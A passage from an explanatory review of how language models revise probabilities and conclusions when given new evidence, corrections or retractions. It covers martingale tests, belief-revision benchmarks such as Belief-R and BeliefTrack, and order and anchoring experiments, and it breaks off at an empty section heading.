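Suppose the household's belief that there is excess lead is 0.90 after the laboratory's report, and it is about to use its home kit. The kit will show excess lead with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which would raise the belief to 0.964. It will show no excess lead with probability 0.30, which would lower the belief to 0.75. The rise is more likely than the fall but smaller, and the average belief after the test is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.90, the same as before the test.

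The same is true of any claim $H$ and any evidence $e$ that may or may not turn up:

$$P(e)\,P(H \mid e) + P(\bar e)\,P(H \mid \bar e) = P(H, e) + P(H, \bar e) = P(H)$$

Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. Updates of the wrong size usually break it, as the household's possible beliefs after the kit show:

| Update slope | Kit shows no excess lead | Kit shows excess lead | Average |
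|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

If a model under-updates, its probabilities drift further in the direction they already lean, and if it over-updates, they drift back towards the middle. The probabilities of a model that ignores the evidence don't drift, so a test for drift cannot detect this failure.

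The averages also assume that the starting belief is accurate, meaning that 90% of wells in this position contain too much lead. If a household starts at 0.70 when the true figure is 90%, perfect updates will raise its belief to 0.74 on average. If it starts at 0.90 when the true figure is 70%, perfect updates will lower its belief to 0.88 on average. An inaccurate starting belief can therefore look like an update of the wrong size.

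Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale property to data that a model makes up. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has a language model invent the other 50. Invented patients carry no information about the drug, so over many repetitions, reading them should not change the model's average prediction. To test this, Falck and colleagues gave the results of 50 coin tosses to models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had them continue the sequence. Most models kept to the property over 25 invented tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they broke it more often over 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also broke it on invented patients with a symptom and a disease.

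### Reasoning that strengthens a first impression

Written reasoning is also text that a model produces for itself. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's first impression predicts where its reasoning will take it. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning step by step and gives a probability after each step. He and colleagues then fit a line to the changes,

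$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a change and $\Delta b$ is the change. The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be 0, and a positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts made 54 combinations in which a model reasoned alone, and 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. For paper review, it was 0.086 using absolute values and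 0.057 using signed values.

A score of 0.037 means that a belief of 0.90 shifts about 3 percentage points further upward than a belief of 0.10 does. This difference is small, but it applies to each step of reasoning and can accumulate. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score across all the tests only slightly, from 0.075 with no system prompt to 0.072. All three negative scores came from paper review with a prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, although one would expect the most entrenchment there.

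Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts when models reasoned alone about future events. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. In these forecasts, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above it. They did not find this link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

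The score partly measures how persuasive the reasoning is to GPT-4o, the second model, because GPT-4o is prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer. An opening that hedges too much would also produce a positive score, just as the cautious household's estimate drifts upwards from 0.70.

### New data and over-reaction

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, used the same slope and found the opposite sign. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks such as finding the combination of ligand, base and solvent that makes a chemical reaction work best. In each round, the model proposed a batch of experiments and then received the measured results. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

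Akke and colleagues first had to deal with a flaw in the slope. Suppose a model steadily believes 0.70, but GPT-5-mini misreads this as 0.80 in one round. The next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated from a high belief. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would then have an expected slope of

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reading errors and $\operatorname{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs. To remove this bias, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one round earlier, whose error should be unrelated to the errors in the change they want to explain:

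$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

For a simulated Bayesian reasoner with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002.

They also compared the total movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, as Augenblick and colleagues did for betting markets, and corrected that measure for noise too. Both measures indicated over-reaction at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones, and the later updates were closer to what Bayes' rule requires. A large first move is not itself an error, because the first results may be the most informative.

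When Akke and colleagues inferred beliefs from the models' choice of experiments instead of their reasoning, the results were similar. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because a model that deliberately tries different options in turn would also appear to have beliefs that rise and then fall.

### Why the signs differ

Reading errors cannot explain the disagreement. He et al. did not correct for them, and random errors would have lowered their scores, so the real entrenchment may be larger than they reported.

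Prior knowledge does not seem to explain the over-reaction either. Akke and colleagues ran each task with the real chemical names, with generic labels, and with the chemistry replaced by unrelated categories such as cars and birds. The models over-reacted in all three versions.

A more likely explanation is that only one study gave the models new evidence. A model that only reasons gets no new data to counter its first impression, and may keep finding arguments for it. In the chemistry tasks, each round adds new measurements to the context, and Akke and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the data already there. Starting beliefs could also contribute. Models would appear entrenched in the reasoning study if their first estimates were too cautious, and would appear to over-react to the first batch of chemistry results if they began with overconfident guesses about untested chemicals.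 Neither study gave the same models both tasks, and the chemistry models were newer.

### How much evidence a belief stands for

GPT-4o, one of the models with positive Martingale Scores, can also give up a strong belief quickly when shown new facts. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for results that surprise a language model, which requires measuring how far each result changes the model's belief. In a diagnostic added in February 2026, GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96, then lowered it to 0.51 after seeing 25 supporting and 25 opposing facts. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had ignored its prior, and calculated that it should have ended at 0.74.

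Whether 0.74 is right depends on how many facts the original belief was worth. If the hypothesis is like a coin's bias, and a prior of 0.96 is worth $w$ facts, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.96w + 25}{w + 50}$$

| Facts that the prior is worth | Correct posterior |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's answer would be correct for a reader whose original belief rested on a single fact. Belief in such a familiar claim is unlikely to rest on only one fact, so GPT-4o probably over-updated, but the diagnostic cannot measure by how much.

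Agarwal and colleagues calculated 0.74 without estimating how much weight the prior should carry. They ask the model the same question equally many times before and after it sees the evidence (30 times each in their main GPT-4o experiments) and count each answer as one observation. The prior and the new evidence therefore get equal weight, regardless of how many facts the model has read. The result would also have been 0.74 with five facts on each side if GPT-4o had still answered 0.51. The system now has a setting that lets researchers choose how much weight the evidence gets.

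The correct answer could even be 0.96. If the hypothesis is simply true or false, and the facts are independent and equally strong, the 25 likelihood ratios in its favour cancel the 25 against it. GPT-4o may also have understood the task differently. The system's standard prompt calls for a judgement "based on the available evidence from prior experiments", which, read literally, means that only the 50 facts count.

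### Updates that shrink during a game

In a game with known rules, an experimenter can calculate how much each move should change a belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt stated how often each type chooses action A. If the first type chooses it 80% of the time and the second 40%, every A should raise the log odds that the opponent is the first type by 0.69, in any round.

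Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs and also decoded beliefs from the models' activations with a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model they trained to predict the opponent's true type. In Llama 3.1 70B, the update slope of the decoded beliefs started at about 1 and fell below 1 as the game continued. Updates also shrank in Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and in a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. The correlation between actual and expected updates, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game and by the third turn in the other two games.

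One possible explanation is that the models track the proportion of A moves rather than the number. Each new move changes the proportion less than the previous move did. The models may also lose part of the record. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, and those in the middle were the hardest.

New evidence arrives in every round of these games, so new evidence does not always cause over-reaction. Using a probe to read the model's beliefs may explain some of the difference from the chemistry study, because a probe trained to find the truth recovers the best information in the activations, which may not be what the model uses when it acts. In about 95% of the simple games, the models would have earned more by playing the best response to the decoded beliefs than they did with their own moves.

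### Combining findings that disagree

Real experiments are a harder test because nobody states how informative each result is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from published data on cancer drugs, gene editing and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 findings about related drugs, genes or cells, and after each one it states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a held-out experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

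Igoe and colleagues express each update in *decibans*, a log-odds scale on which 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. They group cases in which a model started from a similar belief and compare the size of its update with how often the hypothesis turned out to be right. An update of 10 decibans should correspond to tenfold odds in the results. Their slope measures the change in the actual odds for each deciban of the model's update, so a value below 1 means over-reaction. This is the reverse of the update slope:

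| Measure | Under-updating | Proportional | Over-updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update slope | Below 1 | 1 | Above 1 |
| Martingale Score | Above 0 | 0 | Below 0 |
| Movement minus fall in uncertainty | Below 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Igoe and colleagues' slope | Above 1 | 1 | Below 1 |

Every model over-reacted. Qwen3-30B without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes closer to 1, but not as close as the 0.89 of a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained with rewards for accurate probabilities. Random variation in a model's stated probabilities would also lower this slope, because it is unrelated to the outcome.

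Igoe and colleagues also tested conflicting findings. They showed models a supporting finding alone, an opposing finding alone, and then both together. If the findings are independent, the combined effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. In untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, it differed from the sum by 7.54 decibans. In the household example, where the probability should be 0.75 after the laboratory's report and the kit, an error of that size would give either 0.94 or 0.35. Training reduced the discrepancy to less than 1 deciban in the models that state their probabilities in words. Some discrepancy can be legitimate, since findings about related drugs or cells may overlap, but overlap alone would not explain why training removed most of it.

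The order of the findings mattered less. The largest order effect among the trained models favoured earlier evidence by 1.01 decibans, enough to move a belief from 0.50 to 0.56. This effect occurred in a version that outputs a number directly instead of writing one. That version made the most accurate forecasts of all, with a Brier score of 0.177, even though its updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified and its discrepancy on conflicting pairs was 4.16 decibans.

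### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass a consistency test by barely updating. He et al. also had copies of the same model debate, and none of the 18 Martingale Scores for debates about future events differed significantly from 0. However, beliefs moved less in debates than when a model reasoned alone, so part of this apparent improvement may come from smaller updates. Opposite errors can also cancel, so a model that over-reacts to weak evidence and under-reacts to strong evidence, as people do, could have an average score of 0 even if every update is wrong.

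A consistency test also cannot detect a mistaken view of the evidence. If a household thinks the kit is right 99 times in 100, a result showing no excess lead lowers its probability of excess lead from 0.90 to 0.08, when the correct value is 0.75. The household's probabilities are still consistent with one another. To detect the mistake, a researcher would need the kit's true error rate or the results from many wells.

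Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with and without evidence, checking only whether it moved in the right direction. On science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.93 with no evidence and 0.99 with a supporting text. When they added half as many contradictory sentences as the text already contained, confidence was still 0.98. An irrelevant text lowered confidence to 0.86, though it should have had no effect. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, which could change between conditions. On school mathematics problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while the share of correct answers fell from 8% to 2%. A reader who trusted the working would be right to become more confident in the answer it led to, even though that answer was wrong.

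## Benchmarks of belief revision and explicit correction

Researchers have built some benchmarks from problems in which logic alone determines what a reader should conclude after a new statement. For example, if someone withdraws the only measurement that ruled out an explanation, that explanation becomes possible again, however firmly the reader had dismissed it. Each question has one right answer before the new statement and one after it, so researchers don't need to calculate probabilities to test whether a model drops, keeps or restores a conclusion.

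### Belief-R and the suppressed inference

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced Belief-R, an early benchmark of this kind, in *Belief Revision*. They based it on the suppression task, a 1989 experiment in which the psychologist Ruth Byrne found that an extra premise can stop people from making an inference they would otherwise make.

In one item, the first two premises are that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The model should conclude that she will study late. The third premise is that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people take this as a further requirement, and since nobody has said whether the library is open, the expected answer changes to "she may or may not study late". In a matching item, the third premise is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This is only another reason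 to go, so the model should still conclude that she will study late.

The dataset has 1,074 questions that call for an update and 670 that call for keeping the conclusion. Five people judged how the third premise changed the conclusion, and Wilie and colleagues kept only the cases on which at least four agreed. Their main measure, BREU, is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question:

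$$\text{BREU} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{update accuracy} + \text{maintain accuracy})$$

The table shows five of the larger models, answering directly.

| Model | Update accuracy (%) | Maintain accuracy (%) | BREU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17 | 87 | 52 |
| Llama-3 70B | 11 | 92 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 | 83 | 51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35 | 37 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 55 | 35 |

A model that never revised a conclusion would get a BREU of 50, as would one that always answered "may or may not", and no model did much better than that. Wilie and colleagues report that models that were better at updating tended to be worse at keeping conclusions that still held. Asking for intermediate steps made little difference on average, but Mixtral improved on both kinds of question when the prompt told it to plan first, reaching 44% and 53%, so the trade-off is not strict.

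The answer key conflicts with the instructions, which are to choose what necessarily follows if the premises are true. In formal logic, it still follows after the third premise that the student studies late, because the first two premises still hold. A model that applies formal deduction will therefore get every update question wrong and every maintain question right. A low update score could mean either that a model fails to revise its conclusions or that it interprets "if" as in formal logic.

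A much newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, does no better. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) measured its BREU at 49.9 with reasoning switched on and found that it almost never revised a conclusion. They then trained it on formal arguments in which new statements defeat or reinstate earlier conclusions. Its success on unseen problems of that type rose from 20% to 53%, but its BREU barely changed, at 49.6. The training may not have carried over to everyday language, or the model may have kept treating Belief-R as a logic test.

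### When the support disappears

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by editing existing logic problems. A model first judges whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Dhanda then changes one premise and asks again. The change may add support for the statement, add a fact that defeats it, remove its support or add something irrelevant. Removing support is the logical counterpart of undercutting evidence, and the right answer afterwards is "uncertain".

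Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly every time Dhanda added support, but incorrectly every time he removed support or added a defeating fact. Qwen3-4B, more than twice the size, kept its outdated answer in 60% of the cases where it should have changed. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size, did much better, answering 95% of problems correctly before the edits and 85% after. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every edited problem, so it appeared to handle removed support perfectly. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so the percentages are rough, and none of the models is large.

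*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models, some much larger, on longer conversations. Each turn adds one fact about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so the models cannot rely on what they learned in training. The model states whether a hypothesis now holds, and in some conversations also whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it. GPT-5.1 answered 64% of the questions about the hypothesis correctly in the easier version of these conversations and 55% in the harder one.

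Nearly all the models were more accurate when a new fact supported their current answer than when it defeated it, a gap that Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias. The gap is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the right response to a supporting fact after a "yes" is another "yes", so a model that merely repeated its last answer would show the same pattern. Stronger evidence is that several models left their answer unchanged even after correctly labelling a new fact as weakening the hypothesis.

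### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark built around lists of possible explanations. One part tests how models handle corrections that replace earlier evidence. After every turn, the model must name all the explanations that fit the evidence so far. A program works out the correct list, and the model's answer counts as right only if it matches exactly.

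The first task, *rule discovery*, adapts the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Some triples of numbers fit a hidden rule and others don't, and the model has a list of candidate rules, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10". If the triple (3, 8, 1) does not fit the hidden rule, the model can eliminate the second candidate, because the sum is 12, but not the first, because the numbers don't ascend. In the second task, *circuit diagnosis*, an electrical circuit has exactly one fault. The prompt lists the possible faults and the instrument readings each would produce, and every turn supplies new readings.

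Xu and colleagues count three kinds of error:

- **Failed Stay:** the new evidence is redundant, so the correct list stays the same, but the model's list is wrong.
- **Failed Update:** a correction replaces earlier evidence and changes the correct list, but the model doesn't arrive at the new one.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model is right when it sees only the evidence, but wrong when the same evidence comes with irrelevant comments. Some comments flatter the model for favouring a wrong hypothesis, some assert one with great confidence, and some add time pressure.

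### A correction that brings back a hypothesis

One of their circuit problems shows what a correction demands. A battery and a switch feed two parallel branches, and one branch contains the resistors R3 and R4 in series. The first reading shows no current through R4. Four of the eleven possible faults would cause that:

| Fault | Current through R4 | Voltage across R4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the battery gives no output | Zero | Zero |
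| B: the switch is stuck open | Zero | Zero |
| H: R3 is broken | Zero | Zero |
| J: R4 is broken | Zero | Above zero |

The second reading shows no voltage across R4. This rules out J, because a meter connected across the break would show a voltage. The list is now A, B and H.

On the next turn, the user tells the model to discard the second reading and replace it with two others, which show no current through R3 and some voltage across R4. Discarding the old reading makes J a possible fault again. The new voltage reading then rules out A, B and H, so J is the only possible fault left.

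If a model only applied the new readings to its current list, no fault on the list would fit. A reader who works with probabilities has the same problem. If the four faults start out equally likely, J has a probability of 1/4 after the first reading and 0 after the second. New evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so the reader can bring J back only by removing the reading that eliminated it. This restores J's probability to 1/4, and the replacement readings then raise it to 1.

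The model in this example answered H. In its reasoning, it wrote that H predicts no voltage across R4, which contradicts the new reading, but it also wrote, incorrectly, that J predicts the same. Xu and colleagues present this as a case of a model favouring the right hypothesis internally and then failing to report it. The model may simply have misread the table of faults, which would also fit the transcript and would be an error unrelated to holding on to the old reading.

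### How often the models fail

Xu and colleagues tested two open models in detail. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Failure | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | 99 | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| Failed Update | 98 | 98 | 60 | 63 |
| Failed Isolation | 97 | 97 | 84 | 95 |

These rates are higher than a user would see in a single conversation, because the models attempted each problem three times and a single failure counted as failing the problem. A rate of 60% could come from a model that always fails on 60% of the problems and never on the rest, or from one that fails 26% of the time on every problem, since the chance of three successes in a row is then 0.74³, or about 40%. Qwen3.5-9B's true failure rate per attempt on corrected rule problems must therefore be between 26% and 60%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the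 same calculation gives between 73% and 98%, which is very poor even at the low end.

Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot study of 135 rule problems that contained irrelevant comments. The error rate was 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. The pilot did not test corrections separately, and stronger models have come out since.

For the two smaller models, corrections became harder as more turns separated them from the readings they replaced. Confident assertions were the most damaging type of irrelevant comment. Under BeliefTrack's instructions, only test results count as evidence, though in ordinary conversation it might be right to give some weight to a person's claim to be certain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore everything except test results could become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

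### Prompting, training and steering

The obvious remedy is to explain the procedure. Xu and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the models to drop any reading the user had replaced, check every candidate again and restore those that the old reading had excluded. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and so makes similar answers more likely. The reward was the overlap between the model's list $\hat S$ and the correct list $S^*$:

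$$R = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S \cup S^*|}$$

In the circuit example, the answer "H, J" would earn 1/2 and "H" would earn 0. One copy of each model was trained on rules and another on circuits, and each copy was then tested on both tasks. The table gives Failed Update rates as percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
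| No change | 98 | 98 | 60 | 63 |
| Detailed prompt | 80 | 88 | 69 | 64 |
| Trained on rules | 2 | 28 | 8 | 21 |
| Trained on circuits | 74 | 0 | 34 | 16 |

The prompt helped the older model a little and made the newer one slightly worse, so a lack of instructions was evidently not the main problem.

Training reduced failures by 70.9% on average across both models, both tasks and all three kinds of error. Failures fell by an average of about 87% on the task a copy had trained on and about 55% on the other task. Training on rules carried over to circuits better than the reverse. Since the test rules and faults were different from those in training, the models had not just memorised answers. They also became better at ignoring irrelevant comments, although the training examples contained none. Their scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

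Partial credit seems to have helped. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rules but rewarded only exact matches, its average failure rate across both tasks fell from 65% to 31%. When they instead gave partial credit through the overlap reward, the rate fell from 65% to 18%.

They also interrupted conversations and asked the models to rank all the hypotheses by likelihood. In untrained models, a hypothesis that a correction had restored often stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Sometimes a model ranked the right hypothesis first but left it out of its answer.

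Finally, Xu and colleagues steered the untrained models by adding the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations. On rule problems, this reduced Failed Update by 92%, Failed Stay by 79% and Failed Isolation by 49%. Those figures are probably optimistic, because they chose the strength and location of the steering using the same examples they report results on, all of which training had already been shown to fix. On circuit problems, the same settings reduced these failures by only 24%, 21% and 13%. The headline figure of 46.1% is the average of all six reductions.

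### Retracted studies

Outside such puzzles, corrections are often notices about earlier publications. Thelwall (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or whose reliability was in serious doubt. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the model assessed each article 30 times without mentioning a retraction, and rated 190 of the articles highly. It also endorsed well over half of the discredited statements that the researchers took from these articles.

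Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. They very rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly identifying 28 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted when given only titles and abstracts. These results measure whether a model can recall a retraction and don't show how it would respond if the notice were in its context.

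Tay's informal comparison in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* comes closer to that question. Tay asked AI research assistants about a topic on which a prominent paper had been retracted. Undermind, a search tool for academic literature, often mentioned the retraction when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, but failed to when it did not. OpenAI's and Gemini's research tools, which search the open web, reported the retraction after finding a news post about it. Access to the notice therefore explains much of the difference, at least in this small test. However, a tool can mention a retraction more easily than it can remove the paper's influence from the rest of its answer.

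People find it hard to disregard a claim after it has been corrected. In a typical experiment, participants read that a warehouse fire started near carelessly stored chemicals, and later read that this was wrong. The correction reduces the claim's influence on their explanations of the fire but rarely eliminates it. To test a model for the same effect, a researcher would have to compare its conclusions after it reads a claim and its retraction with those it reaches when it has never seen the claim.

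### Newer facts and old documents

When a fact changes, a model should rely on the newer statement and disregard the older one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) studies AI agents that store facts in a memory and look them up later. It reports that models sometimes choose an obsolete value even when the latest statement is also in the context. Replacing an unrelated statement with the obsolete one, while keeping the amount of text constant, made both tested models less accurate. Whenever this replacement turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer was the obsolete value.

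The old statement may not fully explain why the models chose obsolete values. Those values often agreed with what the models had learned in training, while the updates were invented and contradicted it, so a model could have picked the old value because it was already familiar. Using unfamiliar people and places would separate the two explanations.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests whether models stop relying on evidence once it has expired. The benchmark contains 317 recommendations in medicine, law, software and platform policy that experts or authorities later reversed. An outdated document can cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly without the document. For 50 of the reversals, official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. In these cases, the model gets the same document and question twice, once with a date when the advice was valid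 and once with a later date. The *applicability gap* is the rate of old answers on the earlier date minus the rate on the later date. A model whose answers didn't depend on the date would have a gap of 0. A perfect model would have a gap of 1, because it would always give the old answer while the advice was valid and never afterwards.

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes agents that explore simulated business software and write down the rules it follows. In one test, a rule from an earlier version of the software had stopped applying without any announcement. All three models changed the fields that used to trigger the rule, got no effect, and read a list of active rules that no longer included it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the effect failed to appear eight times. Yet all three models kept the rule in their notes with full confidence, partly because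 the program running them asked them to explain values they hadn't predicted but never to check whether an expected effect was missing.

### Why these scores do not measure the size of an update

In BeliefTrack, each reading either rules out a hypothesis completely or leaves it on the list, so the benchmark contains no case in which a model should become somewhat less confident. Exact matching also gives very different mistakes the same score. After the correction in the circuit example, "H, J" and "A, B, H" both count as failures, although the first answer restores the right fault and the second does not reflect the correction at all.

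Belief-R includes uncertain conclusions, but it doesn't measure how uncertain a model considers them. If the library stays open on 95% of evenings, the third premise should lower the probability that the student studies late from nearly 1 to about 0.95. If it stays open on half of them, the probability should fall to about 0.50. "May or may not" is the expected answer in both cases, so a model can choose it after an update of any size.

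Partial credit shows more about a model's errors than all-or-nothing scoring does. In one of Deveci and colleagues' tasks, a model judges the status of several claims at once. Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got every claim right in only 35.8% of problems. However, partial credit counts correct conclusions and does not measure how much the model's confidence in each one changed.

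A benchmark that records probabilities still can't show whether updates are proportional if its score uses only the direction of change. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models withdraw an implied meaning when the speaker cancels it. For example, someone offers to help and is told that a colleague was looking for a person to do a job, which implies that the person offering could do it. The speaker then cancels that implication. The test compares the probability the model gives to the implied meaning before and after the cancellation, and counts any fall as correct, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 scores the same as a drop to 0.10.

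## Experiments that change the order of evidence or plant an anchor

Researchers can detect a wrong update without knowing any likelihood ratios by presenting the same evidence in two orders. For independent evidence about a fixed fact, any difference between the two answers is an error, and a larger difference in log odds means a more serious error. *Anchoring* experiments instead show a model a number or hypothesis that carries little or no evidence and check whether its answer still changes.

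### Missing evidence, misweighing it or following a stray number

Suppose the household's long conversation with a chatbot contains the laboratory's report and, much later, the kit's result. The chatbot puts the probability of excess lead at 0.25 instead of the correct 0.75. It may have missed the laboratory's report, or it may have found both results and given the later one too much weight. It may also have moved its estimate towards 25% because someone mentioned that figure when discussing something else.

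Only a weighing error shows that the model updates by the wrong amount on evidence it has taken in. If the model never found the report, 0.25 is the right answer given the evidence it did find, and a shorter conversation might fix the problem. An irrelevant number has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it warrants no change, and any movement towards it is over-updating. The update slope can't be calculated in this case because that would require dividing by zero, so anchoring studies use other scales.

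### The same observations in different orders

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) tested versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on a curve-fitting task. The model receives a few points from an unknown curve and predicts the curve's height elsewhere, without writing out any reasoning. Lei and Cooper revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the most informative last, or in random order. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own predictions.

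For comparison, Lei and Cooper ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a standard curve-fitting method that updates by Bayes' rule. It always reached the same final state from the same points regardless of their order, but the language models could end up with different beliefs when the order changed. The models' confidence also fell partway through and then recovered, and it fell earlier when the informative points came first. When they inserted a point that contradicted the others, accuracy dropped sharply, and it recovered least when the contradiction came late and few supporting points followed.

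The different final beliefs are errors by Bayes' rule, but the temporary loss of confidence may not be. A Bayesian reader can become less certain after a surprise, as the household does when the kit's result lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.75. The Gaussian process could not do this because its settings were fixed, so its uncertainty depended only on where the points lay along the curve, not on their heights.

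Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured an order effect directly in log odds. Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, reads two short documents that recommend different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and must answer with one of them. Fitch swaps both the order of the documents and the word that each one recommends, which gives four versions of every test. If $e$ is the log odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile", the effect of position is

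$$\frac{(e_1 + e_4) - (e_2 + e_3)}{4}$$

where "Waterfall" is in the second document in versions 1 and 4 and in the first document in versions 2 and 3. A negative value means that the model favours the first document. Using all four versions cancels any general preference for one of the words. This matters because in a pilot without the full set, word preferences alone produced a swing of 1.58, more than the household's log odds should move after the kit's result.

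The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions that Fitch tested. The table shows the five conditions in which the documents did not use "is" followed by the recommended word. The last column gives the probability of the first document's word if nothing apart from the order of the documents favours either word.

| Labels on the documents | Text of the documents | Shift towards the first, in log odds | Probability of the first document's word |
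|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical except for the word | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Neutral | Worded differently | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Official guideline and team update | Identical except for the word | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Official guideline and team update | Worded differently | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Official guideline and team update | Text also describes the source | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the first row, moving a word from the second document to the first raises its probability from 0.29 to 0.71, a change of 1.77 in log odds. This is again more than the kit's result should cause. Across all ten conditions, the shift in probability ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, even though the two documents always disagreed in the same way. Fitch suspected the model was copying a repeated phrase, but removing the phrase from neutrally labelled documents strengthened the preference for the first document.

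The description of the source had about four times as much influence as position. In the last row, the model favoured the recent team update over the older official guideline by 1.05. Adding the position effect gives the update's word a probability of 0.79 when the update comes first and 0.69 when it comes second. Favouring the update may be correct, since a newer statement can supersede an older one, but that doesn't justify the ten-point difference between the two orders. However, Fitch tested only one small model on 13 pairs of words, with prompts much shorter than most real documents.

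### Breaking a tie

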